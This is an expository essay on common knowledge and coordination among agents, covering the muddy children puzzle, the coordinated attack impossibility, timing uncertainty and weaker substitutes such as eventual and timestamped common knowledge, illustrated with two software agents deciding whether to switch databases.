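# Common knowledge among AI agents: whether they can achieve it and whether coordination requires it

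## What common knowledge is and how it differs from everyone knowing

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once one student says it out loud, each knows that the others know, knows that the others know that, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on the idea in 1969, the economist Robert Aumann took it up in 1976, and in the 1980s computer scientists began using it to reason about networks of machines that have to act together.

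Common knowledge matters for coordination because what one agent should do often depends on what it expects another to do, and the other agent is in the same position. It is harder to settle how many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" coordination requires. Some theorems seem to imply that it requires infinitely many, while people and machines appear to coordinate with far fewer.

### A decision that depends on someone else's

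Suppose two software agents, A and B, run a shared service, and each must decide whether to switch it to a new database. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair.

| | B switches | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A switches** | 1, 1 | −9, 0 |
| **A stays** | 0, −9 | 0, 0 |

If both switch, each gains 1. An agent that switches alone loses 9, and an agent that stays put gets 0 whatever the other does. Let p be the probability A assigns to B switching. A's expected payoff from switching is then p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9, which is zero or better only when p is at least 0.9. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, study a game with the same structure and a loss of M in place of 9. Their threshold is M/(M + 1), so a loss of 99 would require 99% confidence.

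The agents' interests don't conflict, since both prefer the same outcome. But B is making the same calculation about A. If A suspects that B puts the chance of A switching below 0.9, A should expect B to stay, and should stay too. So A's confidence in B depends partly on B's confidence in A, which depends partly on A's confidence in B. Both agents may know that the new database is ready and better than the old one, and still not switch.

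### What it means for an agent to know something

The definition of knowledge that computer scientists use for such systems comes from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990). A run is one complete possible course of events in a system of agents. The agents follow a protocol, a rule that specifies what each of them sends and does. The protocol and the facts about the network, such as whether messages can get lost and how long they take, determine which runs are possible. Each agent also has a local history, which is everything it started with and has observed so far. Agent A knows a fact p, written K_A p, if p holds at every combination of possible run and time that is compatible with A's local history. The definition includes time because an agent without a reliable clock may be unsure how far the run has progressed as well as which run it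 is in.

Suppose B receives a message reading "the new database has passed its tests". If the protocol lets only A send that message, and only after the tests have passed, then B knows they have passed, because there is no possible run in which B has this history and the tests have failed. But if A sends the message by mistake in even one possible run, B does not know, however rare the mistake, because the definition of knowledge does not involve probability.

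Only true things can be known in this sense, because the actual run is always among those compatible with the agent's history. As Halpern and Moses point out, the definition also ascribes knowledge to an agent whether or not the agent is aware of it or could compute it. That would be a strange theory of human psychology, but it is a good basis for impossibility results, because if an agent cannot act correctly even when it knows everything its complete history implies, better reasoning will not help.

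An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained on text to produce more text) reads messages and chooses actions. If the model's weights are fixed, its choices can depend only on its context (the text it has been given) and any random draws, so the context serves as its local history.

### From one agent to a group

Halpern and Moses arrange several possible meanings of "the group knows p" from weak to strong. The most important ones follow.

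| Notation | Name | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| D p | distributed knowledge | someone who knew everything that each member knows would know p |
| E p | mutual knowledge of depth 1 | every member knows p |
| E^k p | mutual knowledge of depth k | "everyone knows that", k times over, and then p |
| C p | common knowledge | E^k p holds for every finite k |

A group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that no single agent knows. If A knows that the copied data are intact provided two checksums match, and B knows that the checksums match, then A and B have distributed knowledge that the data are intact, though neither knows it. Either agent could learn it from one message sent by the other. Each state in the table follows from the one below it, and the states are distinct when agents have separate memories and talk over a network. When all the processors share one memory and their knowledge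 depends only on its contents, the states are equivalent, and anything that one processor knows is common knowledge.

Common belief is the same unending hierarchy with "believes" in place of "knows". Beliefs may be false, so A and B can commonly believe that the new database works and both be wrong. Writers often do not distinguish the two. Lederman (2017) notes in *Common Knowledge* that economists have long used "common knowledge" to cover knowledge, belief and certainty alike. Lewis, whose own analysis was about belief, later called his choice of term unfortunate because there was "no assurance that it will be knowledge".

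### The muddy children

A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge. It was already well known when the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version in 1953. A group of children have been playing, and some have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head", and then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly, and answer at the same moment.

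In a two-child version of the puzzle, Alice and Bob are both muddy, and m stands for "at least one child is muddy". Before the father speaks, each child sees the other's mud and so knows m, which means E m holds. But Alice cannot see her own forehead, so for all she knows it is clean. If it were, Bob would see a clean face and could not rule out that neither child was muddy. Alice therefore doesn't know that Bob knows m. Bob likewise doesn't know that Alice knows it, so E^2 m fails.

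If the father skips the announcement and starts asking, both children answer "no". Alice learns nothing from Bob's "no", because he would have said it whether her forehead was clean or muddy. Every later round goes the same way.

With the announcement, both children still answer "no" to the first question, because each sees that the other is muddy and can't tell whether they are muddy too. But Alice can now learn from Bob's "no". If her forehead were clean, Bob would have known from the father's words that he himself was muddy, and he would have said "yes". Since he said "no", Alice can conclude that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way about Alice's answer, and both say "yes" to the second question.

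The father told the children something they both already knew, but his announcement mattered because it deepened what they knew about each other's knowledge. If k children are muddy, E^(k−1) m holds before he speaks and E^k m does not; afterwards m is common knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) observe in *Common knowledge revisited* that this is more than the children need, because E^k m would be enough for them to work out the state of their foreheads. A finite depth is therefore enough in this puzzle, although the required depth grows with the number of muddy children.

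How he told them also matters. If he had taken each child aside without the other noticing and whispered the same sentence, Alice would have learned nothing about what Bob knew, and the questions would not have led either child to an answer.

Lederman discusses a series of examples, due to the philosopher Daniel Greco, that make the same point for every finite depth. A professor will pay each of her students $10 if, without conferring, they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If she first tells the class that she grew up in Maine, "Maine" is the obvious answer. If she whispers it to each student as a secret, everyone knows it, but nobody has much reason to expect the others to write it. She can add to each whisper that she is telling everyone, but that only this student knows she is telling everyone. That yields mutual knowledge of depth 2, but something still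 seems to be missing, and she can keep adding layers in this way indefinitely.

It is less clear how far we can trust the intuition. Lederman suggests that after a few rounds the whispered sentences get so convoluted that students could not be sure the others had followed them. If so, the students may lack one of the lower levels of knowledge after all. That seems right, and it is a reason to rely more on proofs than on intuitions about such stories.

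### Two other ways to describe the same state

The unending list is the most familiar description of common knowledge, but for knowledge as defined above there are two others that come to exactly the same thing. One of them uses a diagram. Draw a dot for each possible situation, and join two dots with a line labelled "Alice" if Alice cannot tell the two situations apart, and likewise for Bob. Before the father speaks there are four dots, and part of the diagram looks like this:

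both muddy —Alice— only Bob muddy —Bob— neither muddy

Everyone knows a fact if it is true at the actual dot and at every dot one line away. Mutual knowledge of depth k requires the fact to be true at every dot within k lines of the actual dot. Common knowledge requires it to be true at every dot that can be reached through any number of lines, whichever agents the lines belong to. In the diagram, m is false only at the "neither muddy" dot, which is two lines from the actual dot, so E m holds but E^2 m fails. The father's announcement removes that dot. m is true at all three remaining dots, so it is common knowledge.

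Alice and Bob each see mud on the other, so both are certain that "neither muddy" is not the actual situation. But in the diagram, a chain of uncertainties links the actual situation to "neither muddy", and one such chain is enough to prevent common knowledge that someone is muddy.

The remaining description is circular. Common knowledge of p is a state X that holds exactly when everyone knows both p and X. In symbols, X ≡ E(p ∧ X), where ∧ means "and"; logicians call a solution of such an equation a fixed point. After the father has spoken, each child knows that someone is muddy and also knows that they are all in this very state. Repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for the X inside it produces the levels of the hierarchy one by one. A contradiction also solves the equation, since nobody can know a contradiction. To exclude such cases, the definition picks the weakest solution, the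 one that every other solution implies.

In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, Clark and Marshall illustrate a circular definition of this kind, proposed by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Two people look at a newspaper photograph of the mayor doctoring the city's books. A second picture beside it shows the two of them looking at both pictures.

### How a finite mind can have it

Knowing an infinite list of things seems like too much for any person or machine. The psychologist Herbert Clark, whom Lederman quotes, thought it required "an infinitely large mental capacity". Clark and Marshall had turned this worry into a paradox. Ann asks Bob whether he has seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. To be sure that he will think of the right film, she must know that he knows what is on, that he knows that she knows, and so on. If every check takes a little time, she should never be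 able to ask the question, yet people ask such questions in a couple of seconds.

Lederman has a persuasive answer to the objection that common knowledge would require people to hold infinitely many beliefs. For every number n above zero, he believes that no one has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times. He holds all of these infinitely many beliefs just by believing that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis similarly saw the hierarchy as a chain of implications that nobody has to work through in their head.

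The chain starts with an event that meets two conditions: whenever it happens, everyone knows that it has happened, and it implies p. Once the event happens, everyone knows p. The first condition holds in every possible run, so everyone knows that it holds. Everyone therefore knows that everyone knows p, and the same reasoning applies again at each level. Halpern and Moses call this the induction rule. An agent that relies on it only has to keep track of whether the event took place.

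Clark and Marshall warned that putting the hierarchy into one circular sentence does not by itself save Ann any checking, since she would still have to verify what the sentence contains. They are right about the sentence, but their warning has less force if Ann checks the event instead.

A mathematical result also suggests that common knowledge is hard to attain for reasons other than its infinitely many levels. Fagin and colleagues cite a result by Michael Fischer and Neil Immerman that if each agent has only finitely many possible local states, as any real machine does, then common knowledge is equivalent to E^k for some sufficiently large k. Yet the proofs that common knowledge is unattainable in various systems still apply to these finite machines.

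### Where common knowledge comes from

Clark and Marshall identified two sources of common knowledge. One is membership of a community. Licensed drivers, for example, have common knowledge of what a red light means. The other is joint presence at an event, as when the father spoke to the children together.

Membership has a fairly exact counterpart among machines, which Halpern and Moses suggest is information that processors are sure to have because someone put it into them before they joined the system. Morris and Shin explain why such information is common knowledge. If a statement is true in every possible state, then everyone knows it in every state. "Everyone knows it" is then also true in every state, so everyone knows that too, and so on. If A and B run the same protocol in every possible run, the protocol is therefore common knowledge between them before either sends a message. The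 argument covers only facts that hold in every possible state of the system. It doesn't cover ordinary empirical facts, such as whether the new database passed its tests this morning, for which Morris and Shin say there is usually good evidence but no iron-clad guarantee.

For new facts to become common knowledge, then, the agents would need something like joint presence, which is harder for machines to get than for children in a room. A message goes from one place to another, and it is not obvious how any exchange of messages could replace a father speaking to everyone at once.

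### Three aims that go by the name of coordination

People use the word "coordination" for at least three different aims, so it helps to specify which one is meant before asking whether it requires common knowledge.

The most demanding is guaranteed simultaneous action, where in every possible run A and B either switch at the same moment or don't switch at all. Two generals want this when they can win only by attacking together and their messengers may not get through. Halpern and Moses proved that under any protocol that achieves this, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

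A weaker goal is to guarantee that if either agent ever switches, the other eventually does too. Fagin and colleagues show that agents can achieve this if every message is guaranteed to arrive, however late. A switches and sends B a message, and B switches when it arrives. How useful this is depends on how much is lost during the delay. The guarantee helps little if A takes the loss of 9 during the hours it spends alone on the new database.

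The last aim is probable success, where the agents accept some risk of a mismatch and try to keep it small. Suppose that under some rule both agents switch in 99 runs out of 100, and in the other run A switches and B never does. A's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90, close to the 1 it would get from perfect coordination. Yet the rule fails both guarantees, because a guarantee must hold in every possible run.

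## Why unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge

Two divisions of an army hold hills on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. If both divisions attack together they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan to attack yet, and neither will attack without being certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost in the dark or be captured. Tonight he gets through every time. How long will the generals need to agree on an attack?

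Unreliable messages can never create common knowledge between two parties, however many arrive. This is the coordinated attack problem, also called the two generals problem, which began as folklore among operating system builders. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (Godard and Perdereau, 2021) traces it to 1975, as a story about gangsters planning a big job. The database researcher Jim Gray named it the "Two Generals Paradox" in 1978. It mattered to Gray because two machines that hold parts of one database must either both record a transaction or both discard it.

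The equivalent requirement for agents A and B is that they switch simultaneously or not at all. This is much stricter than their payoffs require, since switching is worthwhile for an agent that is more than 90% confident the other will switch. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern gives two reasons for leaving out payoffs and probabilities. The first is that the generals want the same thing, so their only obstacle is the unreliable channel. The second is that the probability of a message failing is often very hard to estimate, because a common cause is congestion, which is hard to predict.

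### Why one more acknowledgement never helps

Suppose A sends B the message "switch at midnight" and it arrives. B can't safely switch yet, because A doesn't know that the message arrived and may not switch. So B sends an acknowledgement, and that arrives too. Now A knows that B received the message. But B doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A would not switch without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that last message arrived.

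That shows only that one style of exchange fails. To rule out every protocol, Halpern and Moses argue by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the agents act. Suppose that under some protocol both agents switch at midnight in a run where exactly three messages arrive, the last of them from A to B. Now suppose the third message and all later ones are lost. A has the same local history in both runs, so A switches in both. B must also switch in both, because A may never switch alone, so both agents switch even when only two messages arrive.

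The second message went from B to A, and B can't tell whether it arrived. By the same reasoning B switches either way, A has to follow, and one message is enough. Removing that message too gives a row of four runs, where each label names an agent that cannot tell the two neighbouring runs apart:

3 arrive —A— 2 arrive —B— 1 arrives —A— none arrive

Both agents switch in the run on the left, so they must both switch in the run on the right, where neither has heard anything from the other. This is a contradiction, because they had no plan to switch without hearing anything. The same argument works for any number of messages. If k + 1 messages are enough, the last one makes no difference, so k are enough, and so on down to zero.

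In the comparison run, the later messages must fail as well as the third. If B expects a message that doesn't come, it may send A a query, which would change A's history if it arrived. Since any message can fail, there is also a run in which the query fails, and one such run is enough to break a guarantee.

Even when the messenger gets through every time, each general must still consider it possible that the last message failed, and what the generals can safely do depends on what they consider possible.

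### Where common knowledge comes in

The induction shows that the agents can't coordinate, but it doesn't use the concept of common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also give a longer proof that does. Its first step, Proposition 4, is that generals following a correct protocol attack only when they have common knowledge of the attack.

To prove this, suppose A switches at some moment, and consider every other situation in which A would have the same local history. A's protocol is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action, so A switches in all of those situations. The protocol is also correct, so B switches in all of them too. Both agents therefore switch in every situation compatible with A's history, so A knows that both are switching. The same holds for B. So whenever both agents are switching, everyone knows that they are, and by the induction rule it is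 then common knowledge.

This proof does not require the agents to think about each other's knowledge. A could be a three-line script with no representation of B. The common knowledge follows from the guarantee, because if no possible run contains a lone switch, an agent's own switching is conclusive evidence that the other agent switches too. The proof also assumes nothing about the network, so Proposition 4 applies to reliable channels as well.

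Halpern and Moses say that communication is not guaranteed if two conditions hold. First, it is always possible that no further messages will arrive from some point on. Second, an agent that receives nothing for a while must consider it possible that nobody else received anything during that time either. They prove in Theorem 5 that, at any given time, exactly the same facts are common knowledge in any run of such a system as in a run with the same starting states and clock readings in which no messages have arrived.

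The proof relies on the fact that when p is common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it is, which follows from the circular definition. What a member knows depends only on its local history. So if even one member has the same history in two situations, the same facts are common knowledge in both. Now take a run in which some messages have arrived, and suppose B received the last one. In another possible run, that message never reached B but A's history is the same, so the same facts are common knowledge. Removing the messages one at a time in this way leads to the run in which no messages arrive, without changing what is common knowledge at any step.

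The theorem covers every fact, including facts about the messages themselves. So, as Halpern puts it, the generals can never have common knowledge that any message has arrived. Even if A and B exchanged a million messages without a failure, they would still not have common knowledge that the first one arrived.

Halpern and Moses's Corollary 6 combines the two results. In a silent run nobody attacks, so "both generals are attacking" is false there and can't be common knowledge. By Theorem 5, it isn't common knowledge in any other run either. But by Proposition 4, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge. So under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks. Doing nothing satisfies the rule against lone attacks, but A and B would likewise stay on the old database forever and each get 0.

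Computer scientists already knew that coordinated attack was impossible; Yemini and Cohen had published a detailed proof in 1979. In Halpern's view, the later proof also explains why. Guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge, which agents can't get over an unreliable channel. It is useful to keep these two claims separate because changing the task affects only whether the agents need common knowledge, and changing the channel affects only whether they can get it.

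### Each message adds one level

Acknowledgements do deepen the agents' mutual knowledge. Let s be the fact that A sent the proposal. A knows s from the start, and each message that arrives adds exactly one level to the agents' mutual knowledge of s.

| Messages that have arrived | What the latest one added | Mutual knowledge of s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | none |
| 1 | B knows s | depth 1 |
| 2 | A knows that B knows s | depth 2 |
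| 3 | B knows that A knows that B knows s | depth 3 |
| k | one more "knows that" | depth k |

If enough messages arrive, the agents can therefore reach any finite depth of knowledge. A large enough finite depth is sufficient in the muddy children puzzle, but no finite depth is sufficient for coordinated attack. Coordinated attack is thus a counterexample to the common suggestion, noted by Halpern and Moses, that whenever common knowledge is enough for an action, a large enough finite depth is too.

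Suppose A and B adopt the rule "switch at midnight if we have reached depth 10". They reach depth 10 when the tenth message arrives, but its sender can't tell whether the depth is 10 or still 9. If the sender switches, it may be switching at depth 9, so the other agent must also switch at depth 9. The same problem then arises at depth 9 and at each lower depth, so the threshold falls to zero. By contrast, a muddy child only has to work out whether its own forehead is muddy, and what the other children do next doesn't affect whether its answer is correct.

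### What the impossibility depends on

The result rests on four premises:

- **No message, no action.** If no messages arrive, neither agent switches.
- **No lone action.** There is no possible run in which one agent switches and the other doesn't.
- **Undetected loss.** Any message can fail to arrive without its sender finding out.
- **Determinism.** Each agent's local history settles what it does.

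Dropping determinism helps the least. Halpern and Moses count an agent's coin tosses as part of its local history, so if an agent acts on past tosses, its history still determines its action. If B instead decides by a fresh toss that A can't see, then in some run A switches and B doesn't, which is worse. Randomised protocols help only if the agents also accept some risk of a mismatch. This also applies to an LLM agent that samples its outputs at random.

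Halpern and Moses point out that if the agents accept a small risk of one attacking alone, then under suitable assumptions about delivery they can easily make it very likely that when one attacks, the other does too. Relaxing only the timing is not enough. Using a variant of the same argument, Halpern and Moses show that when messages can fail, no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. A one-sided guarantee is still possible. If A switches at any time it chooses and B switches only after hearing from A, then B never switches before A. The induction fails here because A's switching no longer requires B to switch.

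If senders always found out by a known time whether their messages had arrived, the problem would disappear. A would propose midnight well in advance and switch only if it learned that the proposal had arrived. B would know that A had learned this. But confirmation normally travels over the same network as the message and can fail in the same way. Guaranteed delivery would also eliminate undetected loss, but it isn't sufficient if the agents don't know how long a message takes.

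### How much loss is too much

Godard and Perdereau examine assumptions between perfect delivery and the possibility that any message is lost. They complain that textbooks rarely discuss how drastic the usual assumption is, and that if every message can fail, the impossibility is obvious. It is obvious for the task they study, which computer scientists call consensus. Each agent starts with a preference, and both must eventually make the same decision, which must match their preferences if those agree. Two agents with different preferences who never hear from each other clearly can't do this. The impossibility is less obvious for the generals, who are allowed to stay put when they hear nothing, so their case needs the induction.

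In Godard and Perdereau's model, both agents send a message in each round. Whether they can reach consensus depends on which messages can fail.

| Messages that can fail | Is consensus possible? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, in 1 round |
| Only those from one agent, and both know which | Yes, in 1 round |
| Only those from one agent, but they don't know which | Yes, in 2 rounds |
| The same, and after one failure all that agent's later messages fail | Yes, in 2 rounds |
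| At most one message per round, from either agent | No |
| Any | No |

For example, if only A's messages can fail, both agents adopt B's preference after one round. If two rounds are always enough, both agents can also wait until the second round ends and then act at the same moment, because the rounds are synchronised.

The case where at most one message fails per round is the most surprising. Something gets through in every round, and yet the agents can't be sure of agreeing. Suppose A prefers to stay and B prefers to switch. After one round there are three possibilities, which again form a row:

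B's message fails —B— both arrive —A— A's message fails

At the left end of the row, A has heard nothing. For all A knows, B also prefers to stay, which would make staying compulsory. A must therefore decide to stay, and B must decide the same. At the right end, B has heard nothing, and by the same reasoning both must switch. So the decision has to change between two neighboring possibilities somewhere along the row. But one of the agents can't tell those two apart, so it has to make the same decision in both.

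Adding more rounds doesn't help. There are nine possibilities after two rounds and 3^r after r rounds, and Godard and Perdereau prove that they always form a single unbroken row. This rules out any protocol with a fixed number of rounds, and a longer argument rules out protocols without a fixed number.

Ruling out a single pattern of failures can be enough to break the row. Suppose the agents know that at least one message will arrive in every round, and that one particular endless pattern of failures, in which messages from both agents keep getting through from time to time, will never occur. They can then reach consensus. The excluded pattern leaves a gap in the row, and the agents keep track of roughly where they are, adopting A's preference on one side of the gap and B's on the other. It is hard to imagine a network with such a guarantee. More natural guarantees can be useless. For example,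 if any message can fail, it doesn't help to rule out the run in which every message fails forever.

### Facts that need no messages

Theorem 5 still allows some facts to become common knowledge over an unreliable network. If all the agents can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. This is consistent with the theorem because it also happens in the silent run. Halpern and Moses remark that a shared clock is essentially the only exception. Without one, no fact could become common knowledge that wasn't common knowledge at the start.

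A shared clock lets A and B coordinate if we drop the premise that they never switch without a message. Suppose both start with the built-in rule "switch at midnight", and their clocks agree exactly. They will switch together without exchanging any messages, and it is common knowledge from the beginning that they will.

A and B can't call off such an appointment. Suppose the new database fails a test at eleven o'clock and only A sees the result. A sends B a cancellation. If it doesn't arrive, B has the same history as in a run where the test succeeded and no messages arrived, so B switches at midnight and A has to switch as well. If it arrives, A can't tell, so A still has to switch, and so does B, despite having read the cancellation. Further messages don't change this, for the same reason as before. Under the strict rule, A and B can act on a plan they had at the start, but not on anything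 that only one of them has learned since.

Writing the cancellation to a shared log doesn't help if B reads the log over a network and the read can fail without A finding out, because the log is then just another unreliable channel. It would work like the clock only if, in every possible run, both agents had read the same entry by the same moment.

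## Why uncertain timing prevents common knowledge even when every message arrives

Suppose the network guarantees that every message eventually arrives, and A sends B a message that the new database has passed its tests. The message can't be lost, as it could in the generals' problem, but A and B may still never have common knowledge that A sent it, because they would both have to acquire that knowledge at the same instant.

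The proof for lost messages relied on the fact that if even one member of a group has the same local history in two situations, the same facts are common knowledge in both. Halpern and Moses point out that, as a result, if p is not common knowledge at one moment but is at the next, every member's local history must have changed in between.

A can learn a fact on Monday and B on Tuesday, but they must gain common knowledge of it at the same time.

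### A message that takes one or two seconds

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) give a simple example in *Common Knowledge, Regained*. A sends B a single message, which always arrives after either one second or two. Both agents know this, but the message doesn't state when A sent it, and B has no other way to tell. Let s again be the fact that A sent the message.

B knows s as soon as the message arrives. Delivery may take two seconds, so A knows that B knows s only two seconds after sending. But the message could have taken just one second, in which case A's two-second wait ends one second after the message arrives. B must therefore wait one second after arrival to be sure that A knows that B knows s. A must allow for a two-second delivery plus B's one-second wait, so A can be sure that B has this knowledge only three seconds after sending.

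| Level of knowledge | When it begins |
|---|---|
| B knows s | on arrival |
| A knows that B knows s | 2 seconds after sending |
| B knows that A knows that B knows s | 1 second after arrival |
| A knows that B knows that A knows that B knows s | 3 seconds after sending |
| the next level, for B | 2 seconds after arrival |
| the next level, for A | 4 seconds after sending |

Each further second adds two levels of mutual knowledge. After a minute A and B have reached a depth of about 120, but they never reach every depth.

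A row of runs like the ones for lost messages shows why they can't skip ahead. Times are in seconds, and each label again names the agent that can't tell its neighbours apart:

sent at 0, arrives at 2 —B— sent at 1, arrives at 2 —A— sent at 1, arrives at 3 —B— sent at 2, arrives at 3

The row continues in the same way, with A sending later and later. Ten seconds after the start, the row still leads to a run in which A doesn't send until the eleventh second. In that run s is not yet true at ten seconds, so s can't be common knowledge then. The same argument applies to any other time.

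The one-second difference between fast and slow deliveries prevents common knowledge, however long the delay is. If every message took exactly two seconds, s would be common knowledge two seconds after A sent it. Fagin and colleagues stress that shrinking the uncertainty to a nanosecond doesn't solve the problem. The agents would then gain about two billion levels of knowledge a second but still never reach common knowledge.

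A shared clock solves this problem if A writes the time in the message. If A dates the message 12:00:00, then at 12:00:02 both agents know it must have arrived, and s becomes common knowledge at that moment. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) describes another way to reach common knowledge, a synchronisation point at which all agents exchange what they know simultaneously. Each agent then knows the whole history so far and knows that the others do too.

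Even a shared clock doesn't help agents reach common knowledge if messages are certain to arrive but can take any length of time. Halpern and Moses's proof for lost messages then applies unchanged, because an agent can't tell a lost message from one still on its way.

### Why a longer correspondence doesn't help

A and B might hope to measure the delay by answering each other. Gonczarowski and Moses's Theorem 1 rules this out, however many messages they exchange and whatever the messages contain. In their model each agent has its own clock, and neither knows when either clock started. The delay in each direction stays the same throughout a run, but the agents don't know what it is, except that it is at least one unit of time. Here are two possible runs, with the unit set to a second:

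| True time at which | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A's clock starts | 0 | 1 |
| A sends a message | 5 | 6 |
| B receives it and answers | 7 | 7 |
| A receives the answer | 9 | 10 |

In both runs, A sends the message when its own clock reads 5 and gets the answer when it reads 9. B can't tell the runs apart either. The agents can learn that a round trip takes four seconds, but not how long each direction takes.

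If a fact is not common knowledge at time t in the first run, it is not common knowledge at t + 1 in the second run, because A has the same history at both points. It is then not common knowledge at t + 1 in the first run either, because B has the same history at t + 1 in both runs. Repeating this argument for each following second shows that the fact is not common knowledge at any later time in the first run.

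The proof has to shorten one of the delays, so it does not cover a round trip that takes the minimum of two seconds. In that case, the agents could work out that each direction takes exactly one second, and new common knowledge could arise. Gonczarowski and Moses attribute this exception to measuring time in whole units with a smallest possible delay.

### The Halpern–Moses paradox

Halpern and Moses's Theorem 8 is more general. It covers any system in which the agents can't coordinate their timing perfectly, and they can't if they are even slightly unsure when the others started and how long messages take. In such a system, whatever is common knowledge at the start of a run stays so, and nothing else ever becomes common knowledge. Halpern and Moses argue that practically every real system is like this. The same is true of groups of people, such as the muddy children. They don't all hear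 and understand their father at exactly the same instant, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge among them.

Gonczarowski and Moses draw the same conclusion about video calls. Because internet delays fluctuate, no new idea people raise in a call is common knowledge when the call ends. Even two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, because their brains take a short and uncertain time to register what happened.

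This looks like a paradox because common knowledge seemed to be necessary for agreement and coordinated action. If nobody can attain it, it is hard to see how people and machines agree on anything. Gonczarowski and Moses credit the word "paradox" to Morris's *Coordination, Timing and Common Knowledge* (2014). Their own solution is to redefine common knowledge so that it no longer refers to a single shared moment.

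*Co-operation and Timing* (Morris, 1995) describes a game in which even a few milliseconds of uncertainty about timing matter. In a rough version with A and B's payoffs, each agent chooses at every moment which database to run on, without seeing what the other is doing. Each gains at a rate of 1 while both are on the new database, and an agent that is there alone loses at a rate of 9. Their clocks started at random and independent moments within some very short interval.

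Suppose each agent plans to switch when its clock reaches a certain reading. When the agent with the earlier planned reading reaches it, the other can have switched already only if its clock shows at least the same time, which has a one-half chance. Switching requires 90% confidence, so the first agent does better to wait. The same is true of any later reading, so in equilibrium neither agent ever switches, however small the difference between their clocks. With N players, nobody acts if the confidence each needs is above 1/N. If the clocks agreed perfectly, switching together at any time would be an equilibrium.

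This problem seems narrower than it first appears, because it disappears if the agents can commit in advance. Morris notes that a player would happily commit to starting early, since it would spend only a short time alone. Morris also takes the result as evidence that real coordination depends heavily on people seeing and responding to what others do.

### Weaker states that agents can reach

Halpern and Moses answer the paradox by arguing that only perfectly simultaneous coordination requires common knowledge. For looser kinds of coordination, they define weaker substitutes. Common knowledge of p is the weakest X for which X ≡ E(p ∧ X), where E means "everyone knows". Each substitute keeps this equation but replaces E with a condition that is easier to meet.

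| State | What replaces "everyone knows p" | Coordination it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge within an interval ε | each agent knows p at some point in a period of length ε that includes the present | all act within ε of one another |
| Eventual common knowledge | each agent knows p at some point in the run | if one acts, all do sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | each agent knows p when its own clock reads T | each acts when its own clock reads T |

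If A switches on sending its message and B switches on receiving it, they switch at most two seconds apart. If A instead waits a second and a half after sending, B switches half a second before or after A. Sites in a distributed database likewise record a transaction at slightly different times, which leaves what Halpern and Moses call a "window of vulnerability" while their records disagree. An agent that loses 9 per hour while alone on the new database would lose 0.005 in a two-second mismatch.

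When there is no limit on delivery times, messages can't give agents any common knowledge within a fixed interval that they didn't already have without them. But a message that A broadcasts over a reliable channel does become eventual common knowledge, because whoever receives it knows that everyone else has received it or will. Eventual common knowledge needs the circular definition because it requires more than every finite level of "everyone will at some point know that everyone will at some point know". If the two generals' messengers get through every time and the acknowledgements go on forever, each of those levels holds, but the generals still don't have eventual common knowledge.

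Timestamps are useful when clocks are only roughly right. Suppose A and B's clocks differ by at most three seconds and messages take at most two. A writes that it is sending the message at 12:00:00 by its own clock and that it will arrive by 12:00:05 on both clocks. If each agent switches when its own clock reads 12:00:05, they will switch at most three seconds apart. If the clocks agreed exactly, this would be full common knowledge. The "clock" can also be a count of rounds, so agents who work in numbered phases can all act at the end of phase 4, even if they don't finish it at the same moment. Halpern and Moses think protocol designers often deal with something closer to this state than to true common knowledge.

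### Acting as if a fact were common knowledge

Agents may also act as if they had common knowledge. Suppose A starts treating s as common knowledge one second after sending the message, and B starts when the message arrives. If the message takes one second, they start together. If it takes two, A is wrong for a second. But if they exchange nothing else, neither will ever find out, because each agent could have observed the same things in a run where the message took one second.

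Halpern and Moses call such beliefs internally knowledge consistent, which means that the beliefs are always true in some set of possible runs, and that every local history an agent can have in any run also occurs in that set. An acknowledgement can make this condition fail. If B answers at once and the answer reaches A four seconds after A sent its message, A can tell that both messages took two seconds, and no run with a one-second delivery contains that history.

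The condition ensures that the agents never discover a mistake, but the mistake can still harm them. If A switches during the second when it is wrong, it switches alone. Fagin and colleagues therefore suggest specifying what the agents are supposed to achieve and checking whether they still achieve it under realistic timing. Suppose each muddy child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in a remark, no child hears another's answer before giving their own, and the father waits for all the answers before asking again. The children can then reason as if they had all heard him at once, and their answers will still be right. If they also had to answer at exactly the same instant, reasoning this way would no longer be enough.

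### Agreement among agents who can change their minds

*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) studies agents who can take back what they have said. Scientists in separate labs run different experiments and can't talk to each other. Each must either affirm a hypothesis or suspend judgement, and can change position only a limited number of times. They need a rule under which they all settle on the same position in every possible world, though not necessarily at the same time. They must never settle on affirming the hypothesis when it is false, and must settle on affirming it in at least one world.

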